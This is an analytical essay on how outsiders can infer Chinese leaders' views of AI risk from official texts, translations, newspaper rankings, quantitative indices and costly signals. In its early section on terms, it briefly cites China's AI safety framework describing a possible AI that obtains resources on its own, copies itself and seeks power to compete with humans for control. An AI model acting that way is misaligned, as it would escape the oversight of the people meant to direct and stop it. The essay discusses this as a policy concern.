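# What China's conduct reveals about its leaders' understanding of AI risk and strategic stakes

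## What is being inferred, and about whom?

Chinese companies build the most capable AI models outside the United States, and China's leaders have paid close attention to the technology since about 2017. It is much harder to find out what those leaders expect AI to become and what they fear from it. They deliberate in private and give almost no candid interviews, while the ministers, regulators, newspapers and professors who do speak in public represent many different offices. Outsiders therefore infer the leaders' views from speeches, regulations, budgets, diplomacy and military conduct, and often reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

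The events of September 2026 are a fair example of the difficulty. On the 12th Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay asking for a global slowdown in AI development. On the 13th China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. On the 14th a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman answered a question about Amodei's essay by complaining about "fearmongering" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the White House announced that the two governments would open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual task.) Channing Lee points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), an essay for the American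 think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), that neither government agreed to slow anything down.

Journalists have reached different conclusions about how Chinese leaders see AI risk. Reuters reporters, writing in The Straits Times in 2026, concluded in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that the Chinese authorities consider AI slipping out of human oversight serious enough to plan for. Two weeks later, in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lily Kuo described a government that could respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that officials in Beijing worry first that people will use AI to tear society apart.

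Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because the writers were asking about different things. A government can plan for an AI escaping control and also feel sure that it could shut the AI down. To identify the part that is real, we need to be clearer about the terms, what "understanding" consists of, and whose understanding is in question.

### The AI terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The usual Chinese term for it, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many kinds of request, so an official who endorses it may not be endorsing the goal of matching human beings. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI, and people can expect AGI without expecting superintelligence. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese AI companies have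 come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and suspects that this shapes how they think about risk.

Loss of control (失控) means AI systems acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop. The Chinese officials and experts who drafted a national AI safety framework in 2024 wrote that they could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, until it competed with humans for control. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the drafters added in the newest edition that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

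Catastrophic risk includes loss of control and any other very large harm, such as a biological attack carried out with AI's help. Someone can take the risk of such an attack very seriously and still think loss of control is a fantasy.

The Chinese word that causes the most trouble is *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety and security. Two governments can sign a statement about *anquan* and have different dangers in mind. Lee observes in her SCSP essay that the word's breadth makes it harder to distinguish between the risks of the most advanced models, public safety and the security of the regime. Xi has called for "human control" over AI, and Lee asks whose control he means. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) had already disputed a belief then spreading among Western AI policy researchers that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI were converging.

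### Five things inside "understanding"

To say that a leadership understands AI risk, or fails to, is to make at least five claims at once. They concern

1. attention: how much of their time and notice the leaders give to AI;
2. belief about capability: how powerful they expect AI to become, and how soon;
3. belief about harm: which kinds of damage they think likely, as against merely conceivable;
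4. value: how much they care about avoiding those harms, set against what they hope to win;
5. capacity: whether they could act on any of this, given their officials, their companies, their supply of chips and the foreign partners available to them.

China's own record has a clear case of the first without the second. In 2017 the central government issued a plan to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Ministries, provinces and investors all moved, and Chinese start-ups took 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI firms that year, up from 11 percent the year before. Yet Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that the leaders of that period understood AI mainly through particular uses, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. They did not see what generative models, the kind that write text and make images,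 would be able to do. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese developers turned out to be behind. An observer in 2018 who judged from the plan and the money that Beijing cared a great deal about AI would have been right, and would have learned next to nothing about what Beijing expected AI to become. (Few governments anywhere did better on that point.)

An institution can also notice a danger without expecting it soon. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI might escape control, then ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The ranking is more informative than the acknowledgment, but a reader who only searched such a report for the phrase "loss of control" might miss the ranking and count the think tank as worried.

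Leaders' beliefs also change, so any inference about them applies to a particular time. Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, argues that Chinese policymakers sincerely believe in the dangers of climate change and that they reached this view only at a turning point in the late 2000s. He argues in part that worry about imported oil and gas cannot explain the effort to give up coal, which China has in abundance. He offers this history as a parallel for AI. If the parallel holds, leaders' indifference to AI risk in one year is weak evidence of what they will believe over the next decade.

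Because the five can vary separately, the same act can reflect different states of mind. The rejection of Amodei's slowdown, for example, could have any of four explanations, and the spokesman's complaint about fearmongering fits all of them. Leaders may have doubted that superintelligence was coming and so seen nothing to slow down for. They may have expected it and meant to have it first. They may have expected and dreaded it but taken the proposal for a trap. Amodei had given them some grounds for this by asking Washington, in the same essay, to go on restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Castillo and Chan note. Or they may have wanted a slowdown but declined because they could not hold back their own firms and provinces, or had no means of checking on American ones.

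The September commentary looks less contradictory in this light. The Reuters reporters had good evidence that officials are paying attention to AI risk and treat loss of control as a possibility worth writing rules about. Kuo's subject was closer to the authorities' confidence in their own capacity. Thorbecke was ranking harms. They still disagree about whether China's top leaders think an escaped AI could be stopped, and counting how often official documents mention the risk won't settle that.

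### Who the leadership is

The leadership, in the strict sense, is Xi Jinping, the Politburo and its Standing Committee. Xi is general secretary of the Communist Party, head of state and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. When the Party last chose the Politburo, in 2022, it had 24 members, seven of whom formed the Standing Committee. Chen Yixin was not a member of the Politburo.

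Most of what outsiders read as "China's" position on AI comes from lower down. Six bodies matter most.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet. It makes the rules on online content, keeps the register of algorithms, runs security assessments and requires labels on AI-generated media. It is a Party organ as well as a regulator.
- TC260, a technical committee that the CAC supervises, writes national cybersecurity standards. It produced the AI safety framework that contains the loss-of-control scenario.
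- The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service. It spies abroad and guards the Party's political security at home.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission, steers economic policy and is central to "AI+", the programme for putting AI into every part of the economy and government.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecommunications and shares the work on AI+.
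- The Ministry of Science and Technology led the carrying-out of the 2017 plan and helped to issue trial rules for the ethical review of research.

Lee's SCSP essay sorts most of these into two camps. The security ministry and the CAC prioritize control, meaning the Party's command over information, data and social order, while the planning commission and the industry ministry prioritize speed, especially in adoption. She sees control versus speed as the main Chinese debate about AI, whereas the American debate is safety versus speed. A smaller community, with the science ministry at its edge, is concerned with the most advanced models but appears to have far less authority than either camp. The division is imperfect, as Lee acknowledges. The industry ministry co-signed the labelling rules, and the CAC, in the control camp, supervises the committee that wrote about runaway AI.

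### Why a ministry's act is not Xi's belief

Chen's essay probably reflects his ministry's concerns rather than Xi's own view. He does open with Xi's instructions on AI, in the translation by Cowhig (2026), *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, and he writes as head of his ministry's Party committee. But the six dangers he lists, which the Chinese financial site 金融界 reproduces in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), are ones an intelligence chief deals with at work: hostile propaganda, cyberattack, espionage, foreign monopoly of technology, strain on social governance, and a changed form of war. Loss of control is not among the headings. This doesn't show that the leadership dismisses it, since Xi had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control", and the CAC's framework covers the scenario at some length. The omission does suggest the weaker conclusion that the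 Party centre had not made loss of control a theme every senior official must repeat.

According to Singer and Sheehan, Chinese agencies also compete fiercely for authority, and the CAC overtook the science ministry as the main regulator of technology after 2020. An agency in that position has reason to stress the dangers that fall under its own powers. Its draft rules also may not reflect the leadership's settled view. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft requiring developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of everything their models learned from or produced, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in public, companies lobbied quietly, and the CAC issued a softer version in July.

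The ministries still all answer to the same Party centre, which at least tolerates any act it lets stand. The choice of lead agency is probably better evidence of the top leaders' views than the wording of any one agency's rules. After ChatGPT appeared, while the economy was weak, the Party gave the planning commission a larger role in AI policy. That seems to reflect the leaders' judgement about growth and control, though bureaucratic manoeuvring may have contributed.

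How Xi spends his own time is even better evidence, at least of what he pays attention to. DigiChina's *Forum* on the July 2026 World AI Conference covers both a keynote that Xi decided to give himself, which is direct evidence about him, and a separate initiative from the CAC and the planning commission, which is primarily evidence about those two agencies. Even a text from close to the centre of power can leave it unclear whose view it expresses. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI might threaten human survival, and readers disagreed over whether it marked a change of policy or only the journal's opinion.

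Company founders are even further removed from the leadership. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked a dozen specialists about the Chinese view. One of them, the economist Martin Chorzempa, thinks Chinese firms are more focused on AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe. Matt Sheehan told Thompson that China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but that they value it for its use across a huge number of industries and, unlike Americans, haven't come to read each new event as a sign that AGI is approaching. Both can be right, since Chorzempa is talking about companies and Sheehan about politicians. Public silence doesn't show agreement either. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quiet of the Chinese discussion to "control, not consent".

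### What hangs on the answer

Whether an agreement is feasible depends on which of the five things are present. A channel for reporting incidents requires only that leaders have noticed that AI systems can misbehave and want to hear of it early. A joint slowdown requires nearly all five. The leaders on both sides would have to expect very capable AI soon, think grave harm likely, care more about avoiding that harm than about building the AI first, and be able to restrain their own companies while checking on the other country's. In September the two governments agreed on a reporting channel but did not take up a slowdown. If even one of the conditions for a slowdown were missing on either side, that would be enough to explain why.

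The answer also matters for how fast rivals develop AI. Thompson often hears the argument in America that the country should slow down before it builds something beyond human control, but that it cannot unless China does, and China will not. The claim that China will not slow down is about what a few people in Beijing think, and Thompson reports that people in the AI industry keep basing national strategy on it just after saying they are not China experts. If the claim is false, the United States is missing a chance to slow down. If it is true and Washington acts as though it were false, the United States slows down alone.

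The remaining danger is that each side misjudges what the other intends. According to a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic matter, but mistrust between them has still grown. When China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, some in Washington interpreted it as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on technology supply chains. Chinese state media called the American slowdown proposals a "Cold War playbook". Such interpretations matter more when people think superintelligence would be more powerful. According to Sheehan, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that a China with superintelligence could wreck American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this and says nuclear specialists find it hard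 to accept. But an American official who holds that view and believes China's leaders share it has a reason to treat every Chinese data centre as preparation for an attack, whatever those leaders think they are building.

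## How can beliefs be read from official texts?

Most of what outsiders know about Beijing's view of AI comes from reading official texts. During the Cold War, analysts who could not interview Politburo members compared what Chinese newspapers printed from one week to the next, and people who study Chinese AI policy do much the same today. They work out how much authority a text carries, compare its wording with earlier texts, consider its intended audience, and check the Chinese original.

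### Ranking the text

The report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, is arguably the most important of all Party documents, according to Snape in *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course*. The general secretary delivers it on behalf of the Central Committee, the body that formally leads the Party between congresses. *How to Read a Party Congress Report* describes it as the agreed position of China's whole leadership class, on which every later plan must be based.

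Newspapers need more careful reading. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the US National Defense University, Godwin and Miller (2013) explain that on foreign disputes only *People's Daily* speaks for the Central Committee, and only in certain formats. Its editorials do, as do pieces under the byline "commentator", which rank one step lower. News reports and articles signed by individuals don't, even though foreigners often quote them. Dispatches from Xinhua, the state news agency, are authoritative only when Xinhua marks them as authorized.

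For AI, the ranking looks roughly like this:

| Kind of text | Whose view it can carry | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Congress reports and Central Committee decisions | The leadership's agreed position | The July 2024 decision calling for a system of AI *anquan* supervision |
| Xi's speeches; summaries of Politburo meetings | Xi himself; the top leaders jointly | The April 2023 summary on general AI |
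| State Council documents | The government, under Party direction | The 2017 AI plan |
| Party journals and newspapers | Anyone from Xi to a staff writer, depending on the byline | The November 2026 warning in *Qiushi* |
| Ministers' speeches and signed articles | The ministry | Chen Yixin's essay |
| Essays by experts | The writer | A professor's article on ChatGPT and national security |

The middle rows are approximate. *Qiushi* prints leaders' speeches as well as ordinary articles, so a reader learns more from the byline than from the journal's name. Formats also fall in and out of use. In August 1999, during a quarrel over Taiwan, *People's Daily* ran a piece by "Observer", a byline it had not used since the 1960s. Analysts had to know the paper's history to see that this was serious.

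More authoritative texts also tend to be less candid. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, compares four Chinese texts of different rank. The highest-ranking, a summary of a State Council meeting, was mainly about reviving the countryside. The gloomiest was an essay by a journalism professor and a master's student, who thought that ChatGPT would reshape the balance of power and divide the world into AI haves and have-nots. Anyone who pooled the four and reported that "Beijing" fears an American AI monopoly would be attributing the essay's view to the government. But the professor and student could say what they thought, while the State Council summary had to be acceptable to the whole cabinet.

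### Comparing the wording

Much of the language in high-ranking texts consists of fixed phrases, which the Party calls *tifa*, or set formulations. RAND's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* explains that a *tifa* expresses a political judgement, that official media repeat it word for word, and that readers can trace it to a particular leader or Party institution. Party leaders treat the wording as scientifically exact, so rephrasing it changes the judgement. When they announce a new *tifa*, officials repeat it, so an official who omits or alters it may be hinting at a dispute.

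The classic case comes from the two years after Mao's death. In February 1977 *People's Daily* pledged the Party to uphold "whatever" Mao had decided. In May 1978 it printed an article titled "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth". Anyone who remembered the earlier pledge could tell that the title meant Mao's word no longer settled arguments, though it sounds like a platitude to an outsider. Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms began that December.

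Smaller changes can matter as much. Beijing had long said it might use force over Taiwan if the island declared independence or if foreign powers intervened to support such a declaration. A government white paper of February 2000 added a third condition, an indefinite refusal by Taipei to negotiate. Readers could recognize this as new only if they knew the earlier statements.

This kind of comparison is less informative for AI, because few phrases about its dangers are old enough to have settled wording. A new phrase may mark a new policy or just be a drafter's choice of words.

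The intended reader matters too. A speech to foreign delegates at an AI conference is meant to make China look responsible, whereas an instruction to provincial officials is meant to tell them what to do. A worry that appears in both is less likely to have been included to impress the delegates. It also matters where a leader's remarks were published. When they appear in Chinese media, officials have vetted the wording, including the English wording. Godwin and Miller advise more caution with remarks reported only by foreign journalists.

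### General AI or AGI?

The phrase 通用人工智能 has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017, but it doesn't by itself show that Beijing has had a plan to build AGI for most of a decade, as some English-speaking readers conclude. 人工智能 means artificial intelligence. 通用 means "all-purpose" or "in general use", and a mechanic might say it of a part that fits many machines. Nothing in the phrase refers to human ability. The same is true of the English "artificial general intelligence", but English speakers know about the comparison with people from the way researchers use the term. Translators therefore go by context, and Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* lists three versions in use: artificial general intelligence, general artificial intelligence and general-purpose artificial intelligence.

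The context favours the modest reading for 2017. Heide finds that the State Council's plan and later documents rarely mention general AI systems, which fits the leaders' narrow idea of AI in those years.

In April 2023 the phrase 通用人工智能 (general AI) appeared for the first time in the published summary of a Politburo meeting, a higher-ranking text than those that had used it before. The sentence read: 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险. Officials were to attach importance to developing general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks. ChatGPT had appeared five months earlier and was striking because a single model could do so many kinds of task.

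Within weeks, the city government of Beijing issued two documents to carry out the new line, and they are mainly about large models of that type. The city planned to pool and subsidize computing power, gather training data and have independent bodies devise tests. It also wanted research on reasoning, AI agents, other routes to general AI and "intent alignment", which means getting models to do what people intend. These topics suggest that someone in the city government had been following the Western laboratories. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper that explains the Party's economic policy, defined general AI as an AI system "with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition describes more than a versatile tool, but it doesn't require the system to match human abilities.

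"General AI" is probably the best translation of the term in the 2023 sentence. Read that way, the sentence supports the claim that the top leaders wanted China to have what OpenAI had. We can't infer from it whether, or when, they expected machines to equal people.

The five-year plan of March 2026 uses the phrase again, in less than half a sentence of a document of some 140 pages. Five-year plans commit state resources and affect officials' careers, so the phrase's inclusion matters. Readers who translate it as AGI will conclude that the planners treated a momentous invention very casually, while those who translate it as general-purpose AI will find the length about right. The brevity is therefore not evidence that the planners failed to understand AGI, because that argument assumes the phrase means AGI.

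### What *anquan* and "controllable" do to a sentence

Heide quotes Xi as calling for "a raised level of AI safety governance". The words come from the summary of a May 2023 meeting of the Party's National Security Commission, which Xi chairs. The Chinese phrase is 网络数据人工智能安全治理, the governance of network, data and AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "safety" or "security". It comes straight after a call to safeguard political security, and Xinhua's English version uses "security".

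Translating *anquan* as "safety" suggests to an English reader that Xi worries about models misbehaving, while "security" groups AI with networks and data as something that enemies can attack and the state must police. The neighbouring words and the body that met both favour "security", but they don't exclude "safety", since a model that escaped its operators would also be a failure of *anquan*. The original sentence alone is therefore not enough to conclude that Xi called for AI safety, or that he cares only about the security of the regime.

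可控, "controllable", is harder to interpret because it leaves out who is in control and what might go wrong. The 2017 plan uses it in the formula 安全、可靠、可控 (safe or secure, reliable and controllable), but its meaning depends on the subject. In writing about chips and operating systems, it usually follows 自主, "self-reliant", and means that no foreign government can cut off the supply. In 2014 China's banking regulator told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. Foreign suppliers were told this was about cybersecurity, but they took it as an order to buy Chinese products. In a rule about chatbots, "controllable" refers to control over what the public reads. It means what a safety researcher in California would assume only when the sentence is about a system that people might be unable to stop.

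The 2017 formula fits all of these, so counting how often 可控 (controllable) occurs in Chinese AI policy doesn't measure any one of them. 失控 (loss of control) is better evidence because, in a passage about AI acting on its own, it refers to the danger itself. Xi's phrase "human control" at least partly identifies the controller.

### A test with known outcomes: warnings before war

Readings of official texts are easy to produce but hard to check. Godwin and Miller could check theirs against a public outcome, whether China attacked. They followed Chinese warnings before the interventions in Korea (1950), India (1962) and Vietnam (1979) and the border clashes with the Soviet Union (1969), and in several crises where China held back. As a crisis grew, higher offices issued the warnings and used harsher stock phrases. One of the milder phrases accused an adversary of "playing with fire", while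 one of the most severe told it not to complain later that it had received no clear warning.

Godwin and Miller's fullest case is China's warnings to Vietnam before the 1979 war. In July 1978 provincial officials protested border incidents. A vice foreign minister took up the complaint in August, and *People's Daily* published its first authoritative comment on 4 September. On 7 November the Foreign Ministry said for the first time that China had shown restraint and Hanoi should not mistake this for weakness. Three days later an editorial asked "How far will you go?" On 25 December another editorial, "Our Forbearance Is Limited", said that Vietnam had gone far enough. Godwin and Miller take that editorial as the sign that Beijing had decided on war. Chinese troops crossed the border nearly eight weeks later, on 17 February 1979.

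Beijing used the same ladder of warnings over Taiwan in 1991, 1995, 1999 and 2003–04 and never attacked, though it fired missiles into nearby waters in 1995 and 1996. The 1999 warnings were the sharpest since the Cold War. They stopped within days of a September meeting at which President Clinton assured Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, that American policy had not changed. Godwin and Miller interpret this to mean that the warnings were conditional and the other side gave way. That may well be right, but the same warnings would have appeared in the newspapers if Beijing had been bluffing. The ladder shows how seriously Beijing wants others to take a dispute, but it is a poorer guide to what Beijing will do.

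They also found that the stock phrases appear constantly in low-ranking commentary, where they mean little. An analyst who searched for "playing with fire" without checking the source would get a false warning of war every few months.

This supports the ranking of texts, but it only weakly supports reading beliefs about AI from official prose. A threat works only if the adversary understands it, so Beijing has good reason to keep the wording of its threats consistent and clear to foreigners. It has no such reason to let foreigners work out when it expects AGI to arrive.

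### Training a model on the front page

Chan and Zhong (2018), in *Reading China*, used a program instead of a human reader. They collected nearly everything *People's Daily* had printed from its founding in May 1946 to March 2019: 1,910,989 articles, 11.8 percent of them from the front page. They trained a neural network on five years of articles to predict, from an article's text and a few facts such as its length, whether the editors had put it on page one. A network that predicts this well has in effect learned what the editors think is important.

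They then tested the network on the next quarter's articles. If its score jumped or collapsed, the newspaper's priorities had probably changed; otherwise, they had presumably held. The two researchers repeated this test for every quarter since 1951, moving the five-year window forward one quarter at a time.

The score needs some care, because a program that always answered "not on the front page" would be right almost 90 percent of the time and would have learned nothing. Chan and Zhong used the F1 score, which combines precision (of the articles the program assigned to the front page, the share that really appeared there) with recall (of the articles that really appeared there, the share the program found):

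F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Policy Change Index for a quarter *s* is the gap between the score on articles held back from the five-year window *T* and the score on the new quarter:

PCI(*s*) = |F1(*T*) − F1(*s*)|

Under Xi, the score within the window was about 0.7, lower than for most earlier periods. Chan and Zhong suspect this is because his policies pointed both towards the market and towards the state. But the score measures how well the program predicts page numbers, and they give no overall figure for how well the index predicts policy.

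Chan and Zhong instead compare the index with history. The index moved months before the Great Leap Forward of 1958, the reforms of 1978, the faster market reforms of 1993 and the slow-down of 2004–05. It gave no warning of the Cultural Revolution in 1966 or the huge stimulus of 2008, and it missed the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 and the halt to reform that followed. Chan and Zhong report no major false alarms.

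This test was easier than real forecasting because the researchers already knew the history when they matched it to the spikes, and they chose a five-year window after trying others. The part of the program that handles word meanings was trained on articles up to 2017, so even its reading of the 1950s contained some hindsight, as they acknowledge. They made only one real forecast, which succeeded. From a spike in early 2019, they judged that China would not give ground to Washington on state industry, and Zhong (2024) recalls in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves* that the trade talks broke down two weeks after the index had indicated this.

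The decisions the index missed are more instructive for AI. Mao prepared the Cultural Revolution in secret, and the stimulus was a hurried response to a foreign shock. An index built on publicity cannot predict secret or hurried decisions, so it would also miss a hidden AI programme or an emergency response to an AI accident. Even when it works, the index measures what the Party wants people to pay attention to. A run of front-page articles on AI would therefore be evidence that the Party wanted attention on the subject, but not of what its leaders believed about it.

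### Scoring a leader's verbs

Operational code analysis tries to identify a leader's beliefs directly. Nathan Leites developed it in the 1950s to study the Bolsheviks, and Alexander George later reduced it to ten questions. Five concern how a leader thinks the political world works, such as whether it is hostile or friendly and how far anyone can control events. The other five concern how he thinks one should act in it. Since the 1970s researchers have gradually shifted to answering these questions with software, which picks out the verbs in a speech and sorts them by who is acting and whether the action is friendly or hostile. The score for belief in control over events is essentially the share of these actions that the speaker attributes to himself or his own side.

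*Prospect theory, operational code analysis, and risk-taking behaviour* (Feng and He, 2018) applied this to 73 speeches on foreign affairs that Xi gave between 2008 and 2015. On a scale from 0 to 1, his score for control was 0.115 higher in 2014 and 0.083 higher in 2015 than in the years before he took power. Both differences were statistically significant, but a smaller rise in 2013 was not. Feng and He connected the rise to prospect theory, the finding in psychology that people avoid risks when they feel they are ahead and take them when they feel they are losing.

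A confident Xi should then have been willing to back down, and they argue that in 2014 he was. China withdrew an oil rig a month early from waters that Vietnam also claims, and it began negotiating with the United States on rules for air encounters after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane. By contrast, the score of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, fell from 0.28 in 2011 to 0.14 in 2012, the year China took a hard line against the Philippines and Japan over disputed islands.

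The pattern rests on two crises for each leader, and Feng and He themselves call the study a "plausibility probe". They also grant that the speeches may express what a group of leaders agreed on. Xi's score may have risen because he went from vice-president to president. Presidents spend more of their speeches announcing what "we" will do, which would raise the score without any change of mind. The speeches were also in the Foreign Ministry's English, so the software counted verbs that translators had chosen. None of the ten questions is about technology, so at best the method could show that Xi feels in command of events generally. Inferring what he thinks about AI would take a further argument.

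### What official texts leave out

Some sentences are in a document because documents of that kind always include them. Creemers observes that experts close to the Chinese state write about any new technology in much the same way, describing it, listing its benefits and risks, and recommending what the authorities should do. A section on risks in a Chinese paper on AI is therefore weak evidence that its author is worried, since an unworried author would have included one too. The phrase "attach importance to preventing risks" in the Politburo's sentence is also somewhat formulaic. Habit is a less likely explanation when a document names an unusual danger, ranks dangers or gives an order to a specific agency.

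Silence is just as hard to interpret, because official texts can leave out matters that leaders take seriously. On 4 June 1989 *People's Daily* gave the killings around Tiananmen Square a single article of barely a hundred words. The leaders plainly thought the matter serious, and they later removed both the paper's director and its chief editor. Official texts also concealed the camps in Xinjiang, and China Heritage's *China Watching* describes how researchers pieced together the evidence from satellite photographs, building tenders, job advertisements and leaked papers. If China's leaders were seriously frightened of an AI system that a Chinese laboratory had built, *People's Daily* might not reveal it.

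Published summaries of closed meetings can also obscure what individual leaders think. The April 2023 sentence begins with "the meeting pointed out" and leaves out who proposed the line, who objected and how long anyone spent on it. The Politburo also holds study sessions at which an expert lectures the members. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, regards the choice of subject as a sign of what the leaders consider important. The choice is good evidence of what has their attention, but it doesn't show what the members thought of the lecture, and the summary usually gives only Xi's closing remarks.

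### Officials have to act on them

Defenders of close reading argue, with good reason, that official texts are more than talk because Chinese officials read them as instructions. The city of Beijing acted on both halves of the Politburo's sentence within weeks. It planned subsidized computing to support development, and addressed risk with tests and with security assessments for models that could sway public opinion. Leaders who know that a phrase will affect funding and careers have reason to choose it carefully.

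Some quantitative evidence links Xi Jinping's speeches to state action. Lim (2025), in *What Xi Jinping's Speeches Tell about His Policy Agenda*, describes how he and two colleagues sorted a database of more than 10,000 documents on Xi's speeches and activities into 25 topics, based on which words tend to occur together. They compared what Xi said with what the state did on two of his favourite subjects, the fight against corruption and the Belt and Road programme of building infrastructure abroad. Words and implementation were strongly correlated on both subjects, although Lim also reports notable discrepancies.

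The reply is more convincing about what leaders want than about what they believe. Officials can carry out an order to develop general AI without knowing or caring what Xi expects it to become. They also don't always carry out even the most authoritative texts. In November 2013, a major Central Committee decision recommitted the Party to market reform, but many of the measures had stalled within two years.

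## How can beliefs be read from actions?

The stalled market reforms show why analysts watch what a government does as well as what it publishes. Actions are usually better evidence than words because a government gives up more to act than to speak, but one action can still fit several states of mind. The leaders may have lost interest in reform, or they may have wanted it as much as ever and failed to overcome resistance from the provinces and state companies.

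### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists and scholars of diplomacy call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. An unworried government may tell a conference that it takes AI risk seriously, just as a worried one will.

Cheap talk can be informative. The game theorists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that it can be more precise when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer, a result that Robert Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, treats as the root of later research on diplomacy. This is a reason to believe a Chinese warning about an AI system loose on the internet more readily than a Chinese assurance about military uses, because a loose system would hurt the listener's country as well as China. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager describes how talk can be informative even when interests clash. A state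 that makes a threat risks damaging its relations with the other side on every other issue, so a state that cares little about the matter has a reason to keep quiet. Threats can therefore be informative even though they are only words. A speech on the dangers of AI threatens nobody, so it doesn't gain credibility in this way.

A costly signal is a statement or act that would hurt a government that did not mean it. The idea comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Michael Spence (1973) showed that when every applicant claims to be able, employers can use education to pick out those who are. This works even if education teaches nothing useful, provided that able people find it easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that an employer pays 100 to people with a degree and 60 to everyone else. If able people value the effort of getting a degree at 25 and less able people at 50, only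 the able will study for the extra 40, so the employer can identify them by their degrees. If the degree becomes easier and those figures fall to 10 and 30, everybody gets one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

Signalling therefore works only if the cost differs enough between senders, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) explains in its account of the work for which Spence shared a Nobel prize. A high cost alone is not enough. A government might spend heavily on a laboratory that tests dangerous AI models, but if its staff also learn how to build such models, a government with no interest in safety might be just as willing to fund it.

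The Academy also describes an outcome in which employers expect nothing from a degree, so nobody gets one. Something similar could happen between governments. If Chinese leaders think Washington will dismiss any restraint as a trick, they have no reason to signal concern through restraint, however worried they are. The absence of such a signal would then be weak evidence that they are unworried.

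### Four ways for a government to pay

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can tie their hands, usually with a public commitment that their own citizens would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by incurring them up front, for example by mobilizing troops. Some evidence suggests that politicians respond to such signals roughly as the theory supposes. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon) reports a survey experiment in which both kinds of signal affected how resolved members of the Israeli parliament judged a state to be.

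Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two types differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does later. That leaves room for two more types. Installment costs are fixed but incurred in the future, such as the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's territory. A government incurs reducible costs up front but recovers part of them by doing what it said it would. For example, a state that builds bomb shelters recovers some of its investment through lower losses if it goes to war. In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a sender more believable even when they were low, while the other three types helped only when they were high.

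*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applies these four types to AI.

| Type of cost | When the government pays | Does its later conduct change the bill? | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Licensing and registration of algorithms; large testing facilities |
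| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers some by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Some of these examples are less informative for China than they might be elsewhere. A government that wanted to supervise online speech would find a register of algorithms, such as the CAC's, useful rather than burdensome. By Spence's condition, the register therefore hardly distinguishes a leadership that fears runaway AI from one that fears dissent. Tying hands is also harder for leaders who control the press, because they can stop most of the public from hearing that they broke a promise. Foreign governments and rivals inside the Party might still punish them for it.

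A costly act also has to be visible to serve as evidence of belief. One of the CSET report's examples is Anthropic, which gave up revenue by delaying the release of its chatbot Claude. NDTV reported that Amodei later said on a podcast that the company had an early version before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of setting off an arms race. Outsiders could only give Anthropic credit for this once they knew the model existed. If Chinese officials have ever quietly persuaded a company to shelve a model, foreign analysts may have missed some of the best evidence of what those officials believe.

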